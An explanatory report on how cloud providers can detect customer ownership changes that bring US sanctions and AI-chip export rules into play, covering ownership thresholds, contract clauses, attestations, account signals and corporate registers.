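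DayOne, a data center company, did have Megaspeed as a tenant, though it supplied data center space and not computing power. It had rented 18 megawatts of capacity to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. In late November 2026 it told its lenders that it was cutting ties, according to people quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Other landlords had already distanced themselves. DayOne acted after BIS had put Speedmatrix itself on the Entity List, by which time a simple search for the tenant's name would have found the listing.

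## Which ownership changes matter, and how stakes are counted

If a restricted buyer takes a stake in a customer that is not on any list, US law may restrict the customer too, depending on the size of the stake, the other shareholders and where the group is headquartered. The provider therefore has more to work out than DayOne did. Four tests cover most cases, and a sale can change the result of one without changing the others.

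| Test | The result changes when | Consequence for a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent or control | An individual reaches 25 percent of the customer or gains control of it | A new name to record and screen, but no restriction in itself |
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | People or companies under blocking sanctions together reach 50 percent | A US provider must stop all service unless it has a license |
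| BIS Affiliates Rule | Companies on the Entity List together reach 50 percent | Exports to the customer need a license, once the rule's suspension ends |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | The ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Chip shipments to the customer need a license, and large-scale remote access may need one too |

### Beneficial owners at 25 percent

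The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, has applied the 25 percent test to banks since 2018. Under its Customer Due Diligence Rule, a bank that opens an account for a company must identify every individual who owns at least 25 percent of it, directly or indirectly. The bank must also identify one person who has significant responsibility for running the company, such as its chief executive. The cloud rule that BIS proposed in 2024 used the same percentage. The bank standard may soon change. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three revisions FinCEN has proposed, including one to how often banks collect the information.

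When an owner's stake passes 25 percent, the provider has another name to compare with sanctions lists. Passing the threshold doesn't make the customer unlawful to serve, and if the name matches nothing, the provider can update its file and keep serving the customer. The test is therefore mainly a way to decide whose names to collect, and it can miss names that matter under the Treasury's sanctions rule.

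### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US sanctions and publishes a list of people and companies whose property it has blocked. Since 2014 it has treated a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. This applies even if OFAC has not listed the company, so searching the list for a customer's name can turn up no match even after a sale has made it illegal to serve that customer.

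This test has the harshest consequences for an American provider. The ban covers nearly all dealings, with no minimum number of chips. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a business that did not know it was dealing with a blocked company, so a provider can break the law even if it never hears about a change in a customer's ownership. OFAC does consider the quality of a company's compliance program when setting a penalty.

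OFAC adds blocked owners' stakes together even if the owners have no connection to each other. Suppose three sanctioned businessmen each buy 20 percent of a cloud customer. Together they own 60 percent, so the customer is blocked. But a provider that asks only for owners of 25 percent or more would not learn their names unless one of them also controlled the customer.

Under this rule, a company is not blocked just because a sanctioned person controls it, for example by running it while owning 10 percent. OFAC advises caution with such companies, partly because it may list them later. A US provider still could not enter a contract that the sanctioned person signs on the company's behalf.

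### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

BIS used to apply the Entity List only to companies named on it. A subsidiary was legally distinct from its listed parent, so exporters could supply it without a license, although BIS advised them to take extra care that the goods did not reach the parent. In September 2025 BIS replaced this approach with the Affiliates Rule. According to a later Federal Register notice, the rule automatically subjects a company to Entity List restrictions if one or more listed entities own a combined stake of at least 50 percent in it, directly or indirectly.

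The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, and planned to restore it a year later. Days before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the 50 percent test will then return, and it can cover a customer whose ownership has not changed. A provider that recorded a listed company's 55 percent stake in 2026 and concluded that no restriction applied would have to reverse that conclusion in January 2027.

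When BIS suspended the rule, it estimated that it would receive 245 fewer license applications over the year. That figure is a poor measure of how many companies the rule covers, because an exporter can stop supplying an affiliate instead of applying for a license.

The Affiliates Rule affects cloud providers in fewer situations than chip sellers, because the Entity List restricts exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS has generally not treated remote use of a computer as an export. The rule would mostly apply to a provider when it installs its own servers at a customer's site or lets the customer download controlled software. A provider's contract may go further than the law. The warranty about listed owners in the AWS customer agreement applies whether or not BIS has suspended the rule.

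The Affiliates Rule also addressed stakes below 50 percent. BIS described significant minority ownership by a listed company, or other close ties such as shared directors, as a red flag, a warning sign that an exporter has to investigate before proceeding. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not establish the percentage had to resolve the question or get a license. The suspension covers the rule's changes to the part of the regulations that contains BIS's red flags. The older advice to be cautious still stands, and the reason for it has not changed, since a listed company that owns 40 percent of a customer may well be able to get chips or computing time through it.

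### Two ways of counting an indirect stake

Most of the difficulty comes from owners who hold their stakes through other companies. One method is to multiply the percentages down each chain of ownership and, if there are several chains, add the results. If a person owns a fraction *p* of a parent that owns a fraction *q* of the customer, the person's stake in the customer through that chain is *p* × *q*. This measures the person's economic interest and is the usual way to count toward 25 percent. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires this method.

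OFAC, by contrast, attributes a company's entire stake in another company to blocked persons if they own at least 50 percent of the first company, and none of it if they own less. The Affiliates Rule leads to the same result, because it counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted through their owners.

Suppose a parent company owns 60 percent of a cloud customer, and unrelated people own the rest. A person under blocking sanctions then buys shares in the parent.

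| Share of the parent bought | Stake in the customer by multiplication | Stake attributed under the 50 percent rule | Is the customer blocked? | Does the buyer reach 25 percent by multiplication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 30 percent | 60 percent | Yes | Yes |
| 49 percent | 29.4 percent | 0 | No | Yes |
| 40 percent | 24 percent | 0 | No | No |

Only the purchase of 50 percent blocks the customer. A provider that multiplied the stakes would get 30 percent, which is below the 50 percent threshold, and wrongly conclude that it could continue. Buying 50 percent of the parent instead of 49 adds only 0.6 percentage points by multiplication, but it determines whether a US provider may serve the customer at all. If the buyer were instead a company on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule were in force, buying 50 percent of the parent would bring the customer under Entity List restrictions.

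The purchase of 40 percent of the parent is the easiest to overlook. The buyer falls just short of the 25 percent test, so the customer could truthfully leave them off a form that covers only that test. But the buyer may be the parent's largest owner and control it in practice, which would make them a beneficial owner under the control test.

The gap between the methods widens in longer chains. If a sanctioned person owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, which owns half of the customer, multiplying the stakes gives that person 12.5 percent of the customer, but OFAC would treat all three companies as blocked.

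Attribution can also be less strict than multiplication. Suppose a sanctioned person owns all of company A, which owns 40 percent of the customer, and 49 percent of company B, which owns the other 60 percent. By multiplication, the person's stake in the customer is 40 + 29.4 = 69.4 percent. Under OFAC's method, only A's 40 percent counts, so the customer is not blocked.

A provider therefore has to record the stake at every link in the chain, not just a final percentage for each owner. It also has to know about co-owners whose individual stakes look too small to matter. Few cloud customers have chains this complicated, but a provider can't tell which ones do from a form that lists only 25 percent owners.

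### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

The restrictions aimed at China's access to AI chips depend less on percentages. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirms that exporters need a license to send these chips to any company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. They also need one if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the company itself is. The group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

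The requirement dates from November 17, 2023, but exporters had come to doubt whether it still applied. In January 2025 BIS moved it, for the most capable chips, into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. The May 2026 guidance confirmed that the older requirement had remained in effect.

A sale can immediately change whether an exporter needs a license. If a corporation in Shenzhen bought Anna Lindqvist's holding company, an exporter would need a license to ship advanced chips to Lindqvist Imaging in Stockholm, even if the company had not moved or changed its business. The application would probably fail, because the January 2026 licensing rule in the Federal Register sets a presumption of denial for exports to companies with a parent in China, wherever those companies are located.

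The country where a company is registered is a poor guide to where it is headquartered. The Alibaba group's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou, China. A provider that checked only where the parent is registered would record an Alibaba subsidiary as having a Cayman Islands parent and miss the headquarters in China.

The May guidance does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent", and it gives no ownership percentage. A company that owns all of another is plainly its parent, but the parent is less clear when a Shenzhen company and a Swedish company each own half of a customer, or when a Chinese investor holds 40 percent and hundreds of small shareholders hold the rest. If the buyer in the worked example were an unlisted Shenzhen company instead of a sanctioned individual, the Treasury's rule would not apply to any of the three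 purchases, and it would be debatable in each case whether the buyer had become the ultimate parent. A cautious provider would treat the 50 percent purchase as a change of parent and check the other two for agreements on board seats and voting.

The test is also hard to apply to individual buyers, because people do not have corporate headquarters. If a Chinese citizen living in Shanghai bought the Luxembourg holding company, the holding company would still be the ultimate parent on a literal reading, and the test would give the same result as before. BIS might argue that the headquarters had moved if the new owner ran the company from Shanghai. The result can also change without any change in ownership, when a parent moves its head office into or out of China.

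### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently the headquarters test mattered much less to cloud providers. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Swedish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company would have had trouble buying advanced chips but could generally have rented them.

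BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrowed this opening by adding 15 CFR 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more favorable than the presumption of denial for shipping chips to the same companies. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social networks are exempt.

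"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is, roughly, the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The most powerful version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 758 of these chips exceed the threshold. Repeating the calculation with Nvidia's published speeds for its other chips shows how much the number depends on the model.

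| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 system, per graphics chip | 40,000 | 301 |

A GB200 NVL72 rack, the type of system that Megaspeed advertises, contains 72 of these graphics chips, so four racks stay under the threshold and five exceed it. In standard servers, 758 H100s need roughly one megawatt before cooling, while Speedmatrix alone rented 18 megawatts from DayOne. The threshold is therefore low for a data center but high for an ordinary startup, and few animation studios would come near it.

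According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the chips a customer uses in a single data center or a set of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot avoid it by spreading a customer across several buildings that run as one system. If a customer uses 300 H100s in Stockholm, 300 in Dublin and 200 in Frankfurt, and the three sites are linked in this way, the total is 800 chips and about 12.7 million TPP. The rule also covers servers assembled abroad if they contain any American content.

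The rule appears not to cover data centers in the United States. BIS describes the rule's purpose as controlling computing power in foreign data centers, and the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Installing chips in Virginia involves none of these. But a US provider with a data center in Ireland or Malaysia would have to comply there.

### When a sale puts a data center over the line

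The rule explicitly covers changes that happen after the chips arrive. A data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a license if the data center later starts providing significant volumes of computing power to companies with a parent in China. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the party holding the chips took part in the original export. The rule relies on an existing definition in the export regulations, which treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer even if the item stays where it is.

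Suppose Lindqvist Imaging has grown to use 800 H100s at a Swedish data center, and a Shenzhen corporation buys the holding company. The data center is then providing 12.7 million TPP to a company with an ultimate parent in China. The rule's wording seems to cover this case. BIS's purpose also supports that reading, since exempting existing customers would let a Chinese company gain access by buying one.

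The better reading is probably that the sale of a customer can trigger the restriction by itself, because the prohibited use is defined by who the customer's parent is. The argument against this is that the operator has transferred nothing in the ordinary sense, and the same engineers may be running the same jobs on the same machines. BIS's explanation also refers to a data center that "starts providing" computing power, whereas this one has served the same customer for years, and that passage does not mention the sale of a customer. A provider that relied on this argument without asking BIS would be taking a serious risk.

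Knowledge affects when the provider becomes liable. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider would have a good defense for the period before it found out about the sale if it had seen no sign of it, but not if its account manager had read about it in the newspaper. BIS also expects data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and to check whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This check is wider than the headquarters test because it would include the individual buyer in Shanghai and a Chinese fund with a minority stake.

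A provider that learned of such a sale would have to get a license or reduce the service to below the threshold. Data centers that were already serving Chinese-owned companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to get a license. BIS's explanation includes no similar period for a customer whose ownership changes later.

The effect of a sale may also depend on the provider's other customers. BIS describes the restricted users both as "an entity" and as "companies", so it is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Suppose a data center already rents 700 H100s to various Chinese-owned firms, and a Chinese company buys another customer, which uses 100. The sale would bring the combined total to 800, above the threshold, even though no single customer comes close to it. It is also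 unclear whether a provider should count the chips a customer has reserved, the most it may use at once, or those it is using.

Some of this may become clearer after the comment period closes on January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites, among other issues. In the meantime, BIS has to answer questions about the text, but it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it. One expert quoted by Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

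Under the same rule, losing an American parent matters in some countries. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files regular reports. If an American group sold its Malaysian subsidiary to a Japanese buyer, later shipments to that subsidiary would need a license even though nobody from China was involved.

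### Changes that should start a re-screening

A trigger limited to "the company has been sold" would miss several of these cases, and one set at 25 percent would miss others. Provided that it can learn of them, a provider should re-screen a customer after any of the following changes, at any level of the ownership chain:

- Somebody reaches 25 percent of the customer by multiplication, or gains control without reaching it.
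- A shareholder, or a group of shareholders acting together, reaches 50 percent of any company in the chain.
- The ultimate parent changes, or moves its headquarters to another country.
- A person or company on a sanctions or export-control list acquires a stake of any size.

Small stakes held by listed parties are included because OFAC adds them together. A 20 percent stake that is not prohibited on its own can become part of a prohibited 50 percent total when another listed person buys 30 percent. BIS's red flags are another reason to include small stakes. A listed company with a 30 percent stake and a board seat would not meet the Affiliates Rule's threshold even if the rule were in force, but the provider should still find out who is using the chips. If the customer admits that such an owner exists but cannot or will not give the percentage, the provider should treat the stake as unresolved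 and withhold any quota increase.

Applying the same approach to every minority investor would be excessive. Startups that rent AI chips raise money often, and a provider that re-screened each one whenever a pension fund bought 3 percent would spend most of its effort on investors who raise no legal question. For unlisted minority investors, the provider can sensibly use the size of the customer's account to decide how soon to review a change. If a Chinese fund takes a 15 percent stake in a customer with a dozen chips, the review can wait until the next scheduled one. If the customer has 700 H100s at a foreign data center, the provider should promptly ask about board seats, voting agreements and options to buy more, because one further purchase could give the customer a Chinese parent and require the provider to get a license.

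For the remote-access rule, the provider also needs a running total of the computing power it supplies to Chinese-owned customers across linked data centers. Whoever reviews a sale should see that total alongside the new owner's name. Until BIS says otherwise, it is safer to count all such customers together and to use the capacity available to them rather than their average use.

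## Learning of a change from the customer and from the account

A provider can apply these ownership tests only if it learns that a customer's ownership has changed. It can first ask the customer and check its own account records.

### What cloud contracts require

A change-of-control clause requires a company to tell the other party to a contract when it comes under new ownership, and may also let the other party end the contract. Google (2026) requires this notice in its standard cloud terms, but AWS does not in its customer agreement. Among companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, Nebius asks customers to report some ownership changes, while CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) do not mention them.

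| Provider | Duty to report a change of control | Deadline | Right to end the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 30 days after the change | On 30 days' notice for any reason; at once if continuing would break the law |
| AWS | None | None | On 30 days' notice for any reason; at once to comply with the law |
| Nebius | Only for certain new owners, plus a general duty to report "relevant changes" in the customer's details | Immediately for those owners; seven days for other details | At once if a warranty is false; otherwise on 30 days' notice |
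| CoreWeave | None | None | For nonpayment or a violation of the terms |

Google's clause is the clearest of the four, but a restricted buyer that acquired a customer with 800 H100s could still use 576,000 chip-hours before the 30-day deadline. Google Cloud also defines control as more than 50 percent of a company's votes or equity, so buying exactly half would not require notice, even though it can be enough to block the customer under the Treasury's 50 percent rule.

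It is also unclear whether Google's clause covers a sale higher up the ownership chain. The definition of an affiliate includes companies that control a party "directly or indirectly", but the definition of control lacks those words. If Anna Lindqvist sold her Luxembourg holding company, the buyer's lawyers could argue that the holding company still controlled Lindqvist Imaging and that no notice was due. The better reading is probably that control would have changed, since the buyer could decide how the holding company votes.

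The clause is useful mainly as a source of information. It does not let Google end the contract because of a sale, but Google hardly needs that right because it can end the contract on 30 days' notice. A customer that concealed a sale would be in breach, and would normally have 30 days after a warning to fix the breach, presumably by sending the overdue notice.

Nebius's current terms, dated October 2026, are most explicit about Russia and Belarus. The customer declares that neither it nor its ultimate beneficial owners are in either country, and must immediately report a change in ownership that makes this untrue. It must also immediately report if a party on a sanctions list comes to own or control it. Neither duty covers a Chinese buyer that is not on a sanctions list. Nebius would have to rely on vaguer wording there, such as a duty to report within five days any change that "may affect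 the implementation" of the agreement. A new Chinese parent probably qualifies if it means that somebody needs a US license, but a customer could honestly fail to realize that.

CoreWeave's public terms require customers to update their billing details promptly but not to report a change of ownership. The customer warrants that it is not on a US list of prohibited parties, but the warranty does not cover its owners, so it could remain true after a listed company bought the customer. CoreWeave asks more of companies that are only evaluating its service through its ARENA program. They must supply trade-compliance documents or certifications on request, and they warrant that no affiliate, including any company that controls them, is on a restricted list.

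Published terms may not apply to the largest customers, who often negotiate their own. CoreWeave signed such a contract with Meta in December 2023. It lets either company terminate if one of its direct competitors takes control of the other. CoreWeave was thus willing to accept a change-of-control clause, but this one protects only against commercial rivals. If a Chinese film company bought an animation studio that had the same contract, CoreWeave could not use the clause, because a film company does not compete with a cloud provider.

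A clause written for re-screening would cover sales at any level of the ownership chain and apply at 50 percent or more. It would require the customer to give the name and headquarters of its new ultimate parent within a few days of the sale, and let the provider freeze the customer's quota while it checks those details. The provider would benefit more from notice before the sale, but buyers and sellers often have to keep a deal confidential until it closes.

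### Updating duties in the 2024 proposal

The cloud rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would make some of this a legal requirement. A provider's identification program would have to require foreign customers to notify the provider when they add beneficial owners. The provider would also have to verify periodically that its customer information is still accurate, which could reveal a change that a customer forgot to report.

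The duty to notify would miss some important sales because it covers beneficial owners, not parent companies. Suppose a Shenzhen corporation with thousands of small shareholders bought Lindqvist Imaging. No individual would reach the 25 percent ownership threshold, so Lindqvist would have a new beneficial owner to report only if somebody, perhaps the corporation's chief executive, exercised substantial control over it. Yet Lindqvist's ultimate parent would now be in China, which matters most under the chip rules.

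Industry commenters predicted substantial costs in 2021, before BIS had drafted the updating provisions, so their comments are weak evidence about the cost of updating. Reporting a new owner should take a customer a few minutes. Repeated verification would cost the provider more, but the provider could check heavy users of AI chips often and customers with a few ordinary servers rarely.

### Signed attestations

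Without waiting for the rule, a provider can ask its larger customers for a periodic attestation, a dated statement of who owns the company, signed by a director or another officer. The form should ask for the stake at every link in the ownership chain, the ultimate parent and its headquarters, any owner on a restricted list, and the date of the last change. Asking only whether anything has changed since last time makes mistakes more likely, because the person answering may never have seen the earlier statement. The form should go to somebody who knows about the company's shares, since the engineer who runs the cloud account may not learn of a sale until it is public.

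If a customer company is equally likely to be sold on any day of the year, an annual attestation reveals the sale six months late on average, and a quarterly one about six weeks late. Asking for a new attestation whenever a customer wants more chips would shorten the delay in the cases that matter most.

An ordinary acquirer has little reason to lie about a change of ownership. Its lawyers already fill in similar forms for banks, and a truthful answer will usually lead only to an updated file, while a false one could cause its new subsidiary to lose a service it depends on. A hostile buyer has a strong reason to lie, because the truth would end the access it paid for. An attestation alone will not stop such a buyer, because it will have an officer sign a statement that the old owner is still in place.

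But the lie is of some use to the provider and to investigators, because it leaves a signed and dated false statement, and the signer can no longer claim that nobody asked. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore's police barred Alice Huang from the country over her inaccurate answers, not over the server declarations. Misleading the police is more serious than misleading a cloud provider, but in both situations it may be easier to prove that somebody lied about ownership than to prove where the computing power went.

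A false attestation also gives the provider a reason to close the account without a notice period. Nebius customers warrant that everything they tell the company is accurate and that they will keep it current, and Nebius may terminate immediately if they breach a warranty. The service terms in AWS (2026) are narrower, requiring that information customers supply through its website, including in requests for higher usage limits, be accurate, complete and not misleading. If a lie about ownership amounts to a material breach, AWS can suspend the account at once. The signed attestation may also help the provider show regulators that it tried to learn the truth, unless it had good reason to disbelieve the customer's answer.

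A nominee director with no assets and no reputation in the industry has little to lose and may sign anything for a fee. Some customers will not answer, so the provider needs a consequence for not responding. Nebius may ask for documents to confirm the details a customer gave at signup and suspend access if they do not arrive within five days. That is a short deadline for a company whose lawyers are busy closing a sale, so a provider might reasonably send a reminder before suspending access.

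### Signs in the account record

Providers can also notice changes that nobody reports. None of the following signs proves that a company has been sold, since each has a common innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it may follow a sale | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New administrators | The buyer puts its own staff in charge of the account | An engineer left or changed jobs |
| New billing details | The buyer's finance department takes over payment | A card expired, or the company changed banks |
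| New signatory on contracts | The buyer replaces the management | The company promoted or hired somebody |
| New web domain in email addresses | The staff move to the buyer's email system | The company rebranded |
| New company name | The buyer gives the company its own brand | The company rebranded or changed its legal form |
| Sharp rise in requested chips | The buyer wants the account for its own computing | The company won a contract or began training a larger model |

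Billing details can be especially useful when a customer pays from a bank account, because the payment may show the account holder's name. CoreWeave requires bank transfers for invoices of $20,000 or more. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a customer running 14 H100s for a 30-day month would reach that amount. Nearly every customer large enough to matter under the chip rules would therefore pay by transfer, and a payment from an unfamiliar company would give CoreWeave a name to look up. That company might be a new parent, an existing parent that has centralized its payments, or an outside accounting firm.

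A new login, like new tax and payment details, can be a sign of an asset sale. Under AWS's published conditions for transferring an account, the seller changes the login for the root user, the account's most powerful user, to one the buyer controls. A root login and a tax number that change in the same week are much stronger evidence of a new account holder than either change alone.

A provider can look for these signs without opening the customer's files or models. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law, but its definition of content excludes access controls, permissions and similar account-management data. Nebius makes the same exclusion. Privacy law still applies to the names and email addresses of individual administrators.

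### Combining weak signs

A single new administrator is too common to justify a review, but several changes at once may be worth asking the customer about. Likelihood ratios are one way to combine these signs. A sign's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the company has been sold, divided by the probability if it has not. A ratio of 1 means the sign is useless, and a higher ratio means it points more strongly to a sale.

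The provider begins with the odds of a sale before it has looked at the account, and multiplies them by the ratio for each sign:

odds after the signs = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose 1 percent of customers come under new control in any 90-day period, so the starting odds of a change are 1 to 99.

| Sign within 90 days | Probability after a sale | Probability without a sale | Likelihood ratio |
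|---|---|---|---|
| New administrator | 60 percent | 20 percent | 3 |
| New billing details | 50 percent | 10 percent | 5 |
| New web domain | 20 percent | 2 percent | 10 |
| Sharp rise in requested chips | 20 percent | 10 percent | 2 |

If a customer has a new administrator, the odds that it has been sold rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent. If its billing details are also new, the odds rise to 15 to 99, or 13 percent. A new web domain then raises them to 150 to 99, or 60 percent, and a sharp rise in requested chips raises them to 300 to 99, or 75 percent, though each sign would be easy to dismiss on its own.

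The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely among sold customers or among unsold ones. In practice, signs often share an innocent cause. For example, a new finance chief may replace both the payment card and the account administrator. Suppose that 40 percent of unsold customers with new billing details also have a new administrator, twice the usual rate, while the rate after a sale is still 60 percent. The ratio for the new administrator then falls from 3 to 1.5, and the final probability falls from 75 percent to 60 percent. A rebranding causes a worse problem because it changes the company name, the web domain and every email address at once, so the provider should count those changes as one sign.

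The provider also has to decide how many signs should prompt a question. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, of which 100 are sold in the period, and writes to every customer with both a new administrator and new billing details. If the signs are independent, it will write to 30 customers that have been sold and 198 that have not. If it also waits for a new web domain, it will write to only about ten customers, six of which have been sold, but it will miss the other 94 sales. Since a short email takes little effort, the looser rule is probably better for customers with many AI chips. The score is only an estimate of whether ownership has changed, and most new owners are lawful, so even a score of 75 percent would not justify suspending a customer.

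A provider can replace the invented figures with its own by comparing accounts whose owners reported a sale with accounts that had no sale. This is another reason to adopt a change-of-control clause, because the provider could learn from honest notices what a sale usually looks like in the account record. But the resulting ratios would describe buyers who report their purchases, and might not apply to buyers who hide them.

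A hostile buyer may deliberately leave the account details alone, which would make the absence of the four signs falsely reassuring. With the figures above, a customer that shows none of them has only a 0.2 percent chance of having been sold, down from 1 percent. The most useful sign of a hostile buyer is a rise in requested chips, because it is hard to avoid if the buyer needs more computing power than the company's quota allows. A provider should therefore ask for a new attestation before it approves a large increase, even if nothing else in the account has changed. If the existing quota is large enough, the buyer doesn't need to request more, and the provider will need outside evidence, such as an ownership register, to discover the sale.

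## Finding a change in ownership registers

Many governments require companies to report their beneficial owners to an official register. A provider that can search such a register can check for a sale without relying on the customer to mention it, although the entry is only as accurate as the company's filing. Britain's register, run by Companies House, is one of the most accessible. Anyone can search it for free, and Companies House publishes changes as a live data feed, so a provider could automate most of the checking there.

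A hypothetical British customer, Calder Lane Animation Ltd, belongs entirely to Calder Lane Holdings Ltd, which belongs to its founder, Ruth Calder. The provider would match the customer to its entry in the register, save a record of its owners and compare later updates with that record. If an owner changed, the provider's software would work out the new chain of ownership and screen the new names. A reviewer would then rule out errors and raise an alert.

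### Matching the customer to a company

A search by name can miss the company, perhaps because the customer signed up under a trading name. It can also find the wrong one, such as a sister company or an unrelated business with almost the same name. The second error is worse because the provider doesn't know it has a gap, as it would if it had found no match. It may monitor the wrong company for years and miss a change in its real customer's ownership.

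Using the registration number avoids most of these errors, because a company keeps its number when it changes its name. The number is unique only within one register, so the provider also has to store the country and register. British company numbers have eight characters, and a spreadsheet may drop a leading zero, turning 01234567 into 1234567. Comparing the registered address and the directors' names with what the customer supplied should catch most remaining mistakes.

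The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that a company can get from an accredited issuer, helps match companies across borders. Its public record usually includes the company's national registration number and its legal and headquarters addresses, and often its direct and ultimate parents. The headquarters address is especially useful under the chip rules because, as with Alibaba, it can be in a different country from the legal address. But an LEI parent is a company that includes the customer in its consolidated accounts, so the record would not name Ruth Calder. Companies mostly get an LEI because they trade securities or derivatives, so a small studio may not have one. Holders confirm their details once a year, so a record can be many months out of date, or older if the company has let its registration lapse.

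People are harder to match than companies because they have no public registration number. The British register gives only the month and year of an owner's birth. If 3,000 adults share a name and their births are spread evenly over 62 years (744 months), about four of them will share each month and year of birth. Spellings can also vary, as with the Megaspeed director whose name appears in two versions. When a new owner's name resembles one on a sanctions list, a reviewer should compare nationality, country of residence and other details before treating the two as the same person.

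### Storing the record and receiving updates

At signup, the provider should save a dated list of the owners of both Calder Lane companies, with the type and size of each stake. CompanyRecord (2026), a website about British company data, describes the free register data as "present-tense", and many other registers give even less history. Without this list, the provider may have nothing to compare a later register entry with.

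The Beneficial Ownership Data Standard, which the nonprofit Open Ownership maintains, is a common format for ownership records. It uses separate statements for companies, people and the relationships between them. A relationship statement can give the kind of interest, an exact share or a range, and start and end dates. When something changes, the publisher issues a new statement and keeps the old one, so a reader can reconstruct who owned a company on a particular day. The format makes it easier to join records from several countries, but it does not verify them. Countries that use it can also apply different ownership thresholds.

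The European Union is working on its own common format, a plan that Open Ownership's *European Union takes important steps towards standardised and interoperable beneficial ownership information* calls a critical step toward linking national registers. The European Commission had opened a consultation on a draft by January 2026, according to the Cyprus chamber of commerce (CCCI) circular *Public Consultation of the European Commission Regarding the formats for submitting beneficial* (2026).

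Companies House's *Getting started with the streaming API* explains how to keep a British record current. The provider downloads a snapshot, a complete copy of the data at one moment, and then opens a long-running connection, and Companies House sends each change over it as it happens. Every change carries a number called a timepoint. If the connection breaks, the provider's software reconnects and supplies the last timepoint it processed, and the feed resumes from there. After a long outage, Companies House may no longer have the missed changes, in which case the provider has to load a new snapshot. It should compare that snapshot with its saved records, or it will overlook any sale that took place during the outage.

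A provider can also look up its customers one at a time. CompanyRecord gives a limit of 600 requests every five minutes, which is enough to check 10,000 companies in under 90 minutes. A nightly check would be almost as good as the live feed for this purpose.

### Comparing entries and rebuilding the chain

Most updates are unrelated to a sale; an owner may have moved house or completed an identity check. The feed's format lets Companies House list which fields changed, so the provider's software can ignore a new address and look for a new owner, a departing one, a change in the type of control or a different registration number for a parent company. The documentation defines the dates of an owner's arrival and departure as the dates on which Companies House received notice, so a reviewer cannot use them to establish when the sale took place. A field for sanctioned owners reflects only what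 certain overseas companies declared in their latest filing, so it cannot replace screening.

The software has to monitor every company in the ownership chain. If Ruth Calder sells Calder Lane Holdings, the change will appear under the holding company's number, which the provider will not be monitoring unless it saved that number at signup.

When an owner changes, the software looks up the new one. If the new owner is a company, the software follows the chain of owners until it reaches a natural person, a company with no large owner or a register it cannot search. If it cannot search the register, it should mark the chain as incomplete. Otherwise it might record a British Virgin Islands shell company as the ultimate parent because the search ended there.

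Stakes are difficult to calculate from the British register because its entries give them in bands. According to the British government's *Summary guidance for companies* (2025), the lowest band runs from just over 25 percent up to and including 50 percent. This makes the US Treasury's 50 percent rule hard to apply, since a stake of exactly half, which meets the threshold, falls in the same band as one of 26 percent. Suppose a sanctioned investor is in the lowest band for a holding company, which is in the highest band, 75 percent or more, for a studio. Multiplying the stakes gives the investor between 18.75 and 50 percent of the studio. Under the Treasury's method, the investor's stake is either zero or the holding company's entire stake, and the provider cannot tell which from the register. The investor could also go from 30 to 50 percent of the holding company without changing bands. The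 provider would have to ask the customer for exact figures.

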